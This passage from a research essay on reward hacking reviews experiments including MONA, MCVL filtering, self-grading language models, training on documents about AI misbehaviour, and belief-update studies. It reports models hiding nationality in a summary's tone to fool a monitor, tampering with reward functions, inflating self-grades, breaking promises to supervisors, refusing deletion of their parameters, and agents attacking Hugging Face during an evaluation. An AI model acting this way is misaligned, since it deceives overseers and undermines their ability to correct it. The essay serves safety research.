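In the second, the same model reviewed invented loan applications. It first summarised each application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. The researchers designed the applications so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

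Under ordinary training, the model's summaries soon passed the monitor, yet the decisions were more accurate than they could have been without the nationality. The model had learned to encode the nationality in the tone of the summary. For a Welsh applicant earning $61,468 a year and spending $61,113, it described the finances favourably, while for an English applicant with identical figures it called the margin extremely low. When the researchers changed the nationalities, its performance fell sharply. The MONA model reached about the best accuracy possible without the nationality, and changing the nationalities did not affect its performance. The experiment used five runs.

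The third was a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent received a reward of 1 for each box it pushed into the hole and −0.01 for every other step, and the episode was supposed to end when the camera detected a box going in. An agent that planned far ahead blocked the camera with one box and then pushed both into the hole. A MONA agent with accurate approval pushed in one box, as intended. When the researchers added noise to the approval, agents had to plan further ahead to do the task well, but some planning horizons still gave good performance without the hack.

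A variation on the loan experiment shows why the approval mustn't depend on results. The researchers passed the summary to a frozen copy of the model and used the accuracy of that copy's decision as the approval, instead of asking for a judgement of the summary. The model being trained soon learned to hide the nationality in the summary again, because the frozen copy could respond to it. Farquhar and colleagues warn that delegating approval to a prediction market could cause the same failure, since traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly forecast a high reward. In Arthur's case, a market that paid out on the rating eventually recorded would make the approval depend on the later rater again.

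An agent trained with MONA learns only strategies whose value the overseer can foresee. It would probably never have learned move 37, which the program AlphaGo played in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Experts thought the move was a blunder, but it turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for present systems, for which they think monitoring is usually enough.

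Reward hacking within a single step also remains possible. In the programming experiment, the model could still have written a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. If HACK changes the overseer before the approval arrives, the agent has the same reason to choose it as one-step AIXI has. MONA therefore needs either steps too small for a takeover or approval from Hugh before the action takes effect.

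### Filtering what the agent learns from

The designs so far change how an agent gets its ratings. The agent could also accept any rating but refuse to learn from those that would mislead it. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) applies the idea behind current-reward-function agents to common learning algorithms. The method, MCVL, first trains a reward model on experience that contains no reward hacking. This model predicts the reward for each action. When a new experience arrives, the agent does the following:

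1. If the reward is close to what the reward model predicted, it keeps the experience without further checks.
2. Otherwise, it makes two copies of itself and trains both for the same number of updates, one with the new experience and one without.
3. It simulates how each copy would behave and scores the behaviour with its present reward model and its present estimates of long-term value.
4. It keeps the experience if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well as the other. If not, it discards the experience and starts the task again.

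Suppose Arthur used this filter and hacked Hugh entered 1.0 for HACK. A reward model trained on Hugh's ratings would have predicted 0.2, so the surprise would trigger a check. The copy that learned from the new rating would hack and score 0.2, while the other would choose NULL and score 0.8. Arthur would therefore discard the rating. If he knew about the filter in advance, he would no longer expect hacked Hugh's ratings to count, and the loop would lose the later rater it depends on. (This application to Arthur is not in the paper.)

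Opryshko and colleagues tested MCVL in four grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks, running each ten times. In one robot task, an arm was supposed to reach a target but could earn a bonus of 50 by staying within a small area for 15 steps, as if holding down a hidden button. The ordinary learning algorithms found and used such hacks, but in all seven tasks MCVL performed about as well as an agent trained on the true reward.

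The filter has to look more than one update ahead. When the researchers compared the agent before and after a single update, the check often failed because the agent's behaviour didn't change until its estimates already favoured the hack. By then, the standard it used for the comparison had changed too.

If MCVL's scores are always within ε of the behaviour's true value, the method is also guaranteed to reject any experience that would lower the true value by more than 2ε and accept any that would raise it by more than 2ε. The size of ε depends on errors in the reward model, which add up over the simulated steps, and on errors in the long-term estimates. In most of the grid worlds, the simulations ran for 30 steps and each step counted 0.95 times as much as the one before. If the reward model were wrong by at most 0.01 and the long-term estimates by at most 0.2, ε would be about 15.7 × 0.01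 + 0.21 × 0.2, or 0.2. MCVL would then be certain to reject an experience only if it lowered the true value by more than 0.4.

MCVL needs extra computing time for the copies. Training on the robot tasks took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long as with the ordinary algorithm. MCVL also needs initial experience that is free of hacking. In the task where the researchers tried it without such experience, it offered no protection.

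The researchers also removed the filter and trained the agent on rewards predicted by the initial reward model, which they froze. This simpler agent matched the one trained on true rewards in five of the seven tasks, so a good reward model was enough protection in those tasks. In one of the others, where a supervisor was sometimes absent, the frozen model was inaccurate and performance collapsed, while MCVL still did well. In one run of a robot task, the agent found behaviour for which the frozen model predicted far too much reward. An agent that judges its plans by a learned model of Hugh risks the same failure.

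The last task involved watering tomatoes. A bucket in the grid made every tomato look watered, and MCVL avoided this trap only when its simulations tracked the true state of the tomatoes. An Arthur with the filter would similarly need a way to predict what happens at the terminal without relying on the terminal's reports.

MCVL filters an experience only after the agent has acted. In the experiments, the researchers could restart the task when the filter rejected an experience, but restarting couldn't undo a real takeover. Opryshko and colleagues also warn that a poor initial evaluator can entrench bad preferences. If the reward model has already learned to value a hack, the filter won't reject further experience of it.

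Honest late ratings have the same problem. Suppose Hugh first gives an action 0.8, then discovers that it did serious damage and changes the rating to 0.1. The copy that learns from the correction switches to another action, which the present reward model scores at 0.5. The copy that ignores the correction repeats the original action and scores 0.8, so the agent discards Hugh's correction. To accept it while still rejecting hacked Hugh's ratings, the agent would need evidence about who entered each rating, which comparing scores doesn't provide.

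## Has anything like this been observed in trained systems?

A limited search of research published up to October 2026 found no direct test of the self-confirming loop. Such a test would need a trained model that can change who gives its later ratings. The experimenters would have to measure how likely the model thinks it is to make that change, then alter only this expectation and see whether its behaviour changes accordingly. Several experiments include some of these elements, but most of their results have simpler explanations.

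### What a direct test would look like

Experimenters could give two copies of a model the same information about both raters, but lead one copy to expect that it will take over the rating process and the other to expect that it won't. If the first copy then hacked more often, it might only be imitating the kind of AI it had read about, because it is hard to give a model an expectation about its own behaviour without describing that behaviour.

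One way to tell the two explanations apart is to also vary what the later rater prefers, though none of the studies discussed below proposes this. Hacked Hugh could prefer HACK, as in the original toy case, or still prefer NULL, as in the variant where the hack raises both of his ratings. Suppose one copy of the model assigns a 10 per cent probability to its own hacking and the other assigns 90 per cent.

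| Hacked Hugh's ratings (NULL, HACK) | Expected chance of hacking | One-step reward maximiser | Imitator | Arthur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 1.0 | 10% | HACK | NULL | NULL |
| 0.1, 1.0 | 90% | HACK | HACK | HACK |
| 1.0, 0.9 | 10% | HACK | NULL | NULL |
| 1.0, 0.9 | 90% | HACK | HACK | NULL |

The reward maximiser hacks in every row because Hugh's 0.8 for NULL is lower than either rating that hacked Hugh gives HACK. The imitator does whatever it expects an AI like itself to do. Arthur differs from the imitator only in the last row, where he expects 0.98 for NULL and 0.83 for HACK. An experiment that used only the original ratings could not distinguish Arthur from the imitator.

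Measuring the expectation would also be difficult. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort, 2026) asked language models to predict how often they would do things like give in to pushback or misuse a tool, and compared the predictions with their behaviour in nine evaluations. The correlation was only 0.04, rising to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test items. Asking the same question about "capable AI agents in general" worked just as well, with a correlation of 0.28. Models also predicted less harmful behaviour for themselves than for a generic agent, so a model's low stated chance of hacking may not be the p that guides its choice. Training a model on its own record improved some narrow predictions but also changed the behaviour the model was supposed to predict.

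A suitable setting for an experiment may be easier to find. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) examines agents that rewrite their own harness, the software that surrounds a model and runs it. Later rounds inherit the changes, so an agent that weakens its own evaluation can affect how its successors are scored. Experimenters would still need to measure and alter what such an agent expects itself to do.

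### Models that grade their own work

In REALab, agents had to push blocks around to change their feedback. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) made this much easier by letting language models write their own rewards. They trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles in one sentence. Each training run lasted 500 rounds under one of three conditions.

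- In the control condition, the model answered and received a reward based on an external measure of quality.
- In the "honest" condition, the model also graded its own answer, but the reward still came from the external measure.
- In the self-grade condition, the model's grade was its reward.

The honest and self-grade conditions used the same prompt asking for a grade, so any difference between them should come from whether the grade controlled the reward. When Llama summarised articles in the self-grade condition, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its measured accuracy stayed at about 0.05. In the control condition, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20.

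Africa and Ting define grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. For summaries it was about 0.92 in the self-grade condition and 0.55 in the honest condition, so control of the reward accounts for a difference of about 0.37. Part of the 0.55 may come from the accuracy measure, which counts overlap with a reference summary and can give a good summary a low score. The film reviews have clearer right answers, and inflation there was about 0.20 when the grade set the reward and near zero or negative when it didn't.

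Mistral and Llama both inflated their grades, but Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 in arithmetic, while Llama mostly abandoned the tasks.

Ordinary reinforcement can explain these results, because a model that happens to give itself a high grade becomes more likely to do so again. It doesn't need to understand where the reward comes from, let alone predict its own behaviour. Africa and Ting also prove that if one action always brings the maximum reward of 1 and honest work brings at most r per step, an ideal reward maximiser prefers that action by at least 1 − r. This incentive doesn't depend on any belief like p.

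The self-grading models controlled their ratings from the start, so they never had to decide whether to take control of them, and they graded each answer immediately. The experiment would be closer to Arthur's case if a model could choose in one round whether it or the external measure would rate its earlier choices in the next round. The model would also have to receive ratings for the options it didn't take, because otherwise training would favour HACK through the ordinary incentive.

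Africa and Ting warn that a more capable model might inflate its grades to influence decisions about its deployment, even when the grades don't affect its reward, but they didn't test this.

### Text about AI misbehaviour

Arthur's starting belief could come from what he has read about AI systems. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, by Hu, Wright and colleagues, reports preliminary experiments at Anthropic on whether such text changes behaviour. Reward hacking here means getting a high reward in a way that violates the intent of a request, which includes gaming a badly written test as well as tampering.

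The researchers used a language model to write two sets of documents. One set described a world in which Anthropic's model Claude always hacks its reward when it can, and the other a world in which Claude never does. The documents discussed hacking but contained no demonstrations of it. The researchers continued training several models on one set or the other, then gave them tasks that invited hacking. The table shows how often two of the models hacked.

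| Model | Before the documents | After reading that Claude hacks | After reading that Claude never hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| XL, the largest in a series of internal models | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Haiku | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |

The results were less consistent in other models. One did not hack more after reading that Claude hacks, and another, which often failed to stay on task, did not hack less after reading that Claude never hacks.

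The behaviour closest to reward tampering was replacing the function that tested a program. Haiku attempted this in 0.09 per cent of cases after training on documents that described Claude as reward hacking, followed by light training in how to format its answers, compared with 0.02 per cent without the documents. More realistic training afterwards removed this increase and left only weak effects on milder behaviour. In a separate experiment, models trained on such documents reasoned more about reward after later training in an environment that rewarded hacking, even though ordinary training had previously suppressed this reasoning.

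These documents could have worked in more than one way. Some described Claude's behaviour, which a model might imitate or come to expect of itself. Others said that hacking is always the most efficient way to maximise reward, which a reward-seeking model could use. In the XL model, explicit reasoning about maximising reward rose from 0.5 to 7.3 per cent after training on documents saying that Claude hacks. It also rose, to 2.2 per cent, after training on documents saying the opposite, even though hacking fell. Hu and colleagues attribute this second rise to documents claiming that following the user's intent is the best way to maximise reward. Some of the effect therefore looks like reward-seeking, although imitation probably contributed.

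In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied the text a model is trained on much earlier, while it is first learning language. They compared four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens (short pieces of text). One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1 per cent synthetic documents, which showed AIs misbehaving in high-stakes situations for one model and behaving well in them for the other.

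The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of scenarios, each with one acceptable and one misaligned action. The synthetic documents covered only some of the scenarios. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

| Text about AI in training | Scenarios covered by the documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
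| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about misbehaving AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The extra stories of misbehaviour had a small effect, and only on scenarios like those in the stories. Stories of good behaviour had a much larger effect, which extended to new scenarios. After further training in following instructions and avoiding harm, the model that had read extra stories of misbehaviour did better than the one that had read ordinary web text. But adding the stories only near the end of initial training could make the model worse after this further training. The researchers trained only one model of each kind because of the cost.

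Tice and colleagues call the harmful effect "self-fulfilling misalignment". It is simpler than Arthur's loop. The model learns from text what AI assistants tend to do, and does the same when asked to act as one. The scenarios don't require it to forecast a rating, and its answer is both its prediction of what an AI assistant would do and its own choice. Imitation is enough to explain the results, but they do support one step in the account of Arthur by showing that training text can change what a model expects an AI like itself to do.

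### Changing a belief about the grader

When documents contain both the claim that Claude hacks and the claim that hacking is rewarded, researchers can't tell which one changed the behaviour. For *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) wrote documents only about what a grader (the automated process that scores a model's answers) rewards. They left out descriptions of how models behave, so that a model would have nothing to imitate.

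Researchers trained two copies of the same model on opposite claims and compared what the copies did. In preliminary experiments, a model told about one party's preference had sometimes inferred that others wanted the same thing. So each copy also read that another party, such as OpenAI's leadership, wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. This ruled out the possibility that a copy followed the grader because it had inferred that the other party agreed.

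The main tests used versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, without safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would never use a certain tool, but it couldn't finish the job without that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
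|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had already broken its promise at close to the 87 per cent rate before reading any documents, so the main change was the fall to 9 per cent when it believed that the grader valued honesty. Its honesty depended heavily on what it thought would be rewarded. The researchers found a similar pattern in a task about falsifying reports. Training a model to hack also made its behaviour depend more on such beliefs. For a simple choice of programming style, the average difference between the copies rose from 33 to 86 points in one model and from 2 to 15 in another.

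This is strong evidence of reward-seeking in these versions, although the evidence about how it grew comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. Højmark and colleagues changed what the grader prefers, but the model's actions had no effect on who the grader was. In the toy case, this corresponds to changing Hugh's ratings without changing p. A direct test of Arthur's loop could use their method of training two copies on opposite beliefs, but it couldn't keep their rule against describing the model's behaviour, because the beliefs would be about that behaviour.

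### Changing a belief about the self

Other experiments have changed what models believe about themselves. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained ten language models on short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. They wrote each set of reactions from the point of view of someone with a particular belief, for example that they are incapable, but rarely named the belief. After training, the models chose between six replies to various situations, and they picked the one matching the trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often than before. This happened even for questions about coping or memory, which the training hadn't covered.

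Models trained on the reactions of someone who felt incapable were also about three to six times as likely as models trained on the opposite belief to answer "I don't know" to factual questions they could answer correctly. Wu and colleagues had predicted this from a theory used in cognitive behavioural therapy, in which one belief about the self shapes how a person reacts, what they notice and whether they try. Training on neutral replies did not produce the shift in the models' choices, and neither a generally negative tone nor overlap with the training text fully explained it.

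A model might still be imitating an incapable person in a broad sense, but this result is the closest of these to a self-confirming belief. A model that expects to fail and doesn't try will never discover that it would have answered correctly, like the agent that kept choosing SAFE because it misjudged what it would do after ENTER. For the belief to confirm itself, the model would have to treat its own failures to answer as evidence that it was incapable. For Arthur's version, its expectation would also have to affect who rated it.

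*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) reports a similar effect from a model's beliefs about what it is. Researchers trained one version on statements that it was its parameters and would end when they no longer existed. The training data contained no preferences, intentions or actions, so the model had no behaviour to copy. When a maintainer proposed deleting the parameters, this version refused 45 percentage points more often than the original model. Versions that identified with something else, such as a single running copy or a goal, became more protective of that. They mostly became more willing to accept other changes, so the training didn't make them resist change in general.

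These models seem to have inferred what they should protect from their beliefs about what they were. In Arthur's case, a similar inference might give him a drive to keep control, like the bonus d added to HACK, without raising his estimate of the probability that he will hack. The experiment therefore shows that a model's belief about what it is can change its behaviour, but it doesn't test whether a belief about what it will do next can also do so.

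### Reward hacking during ordinary training

Researchers have also studied models that learn to hack during training, without reading that AIs do so. In 2024, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic investigated whether gaming simple tests could lead to worse behaviour. They trained language models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game, and some models then rewrote their own reward function without being trained to. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reports that this happened in less than 1 per cent of cases, and that neither retraining on honest behaviour nor training against harm eliminated the behaviour. The review calls the evidence on reward hacking a weak positive signal, partly because such a series of tasks may never occur in normal training.

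Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic examined more realistic conditions in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025). According to Højmark and colleagues, the paper found that rewarding a model for hacking can make it misbehave in unrelated situations. It also found that telling the model during training that hacking is acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting, partly prevents this. Højmark and colleagues attribute the improvement to a smaller gap between what developers ask for and what they reward.

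A model that hacks against its instructions might come to see itself as a cheat and then cheat elsewhere, while a model with permission to hack would have no reason to see itself that way. But a simpler explanation is that the model learns to misbehave when a prompt asks it to.

*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) offers some support for the simpler explanation. The researchers trained models on examples of bad behaviour while requesting that behaviour, for instance by asking for code that passed the given tests but failed on other inputs. Across four settings, the models learned less of the unwanted behaviour and kept most of the abilities the researchers wanted. Requests worked best when they already brought out the bad behaviour strongly before training. This makes sense if such requests leave less for training to change.

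Another paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), found that models that had learned to write insecure code under an instruction to be malicious behaved normally by default, but telling them "You are evil" easily brought the wider misbehaviour back. Even the instruction to write insecure code brought some of it back. The models therefore seem to have linked the misbehaviour to certain prompts. Neither explanation requires the models to forecast later ratings.

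Reward-seeking is a better explanation for a more recent experiment. Researchers trained a large language model on 80 production environments that they knew it could hack. In simulated tests, it would tamper with its own reward function and take other harmful actions to satisfy a grader, but it appeared well behaved when there was no clear grader. The researchers found no sign that it sought reward beyond the current episode. This pattern fits a reward maximiser with a limited horizon, and imitation alone wouldn't explain why the misbehaviour depended so much on a grader.

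METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers a case outside simulations, in which OpenAI agents attacked the company Hugging Face during an evaluation. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. That motive suggests reward-seeking more than imitation, but it doesn't show whether the agents' expectations about their own behaviour played any part.
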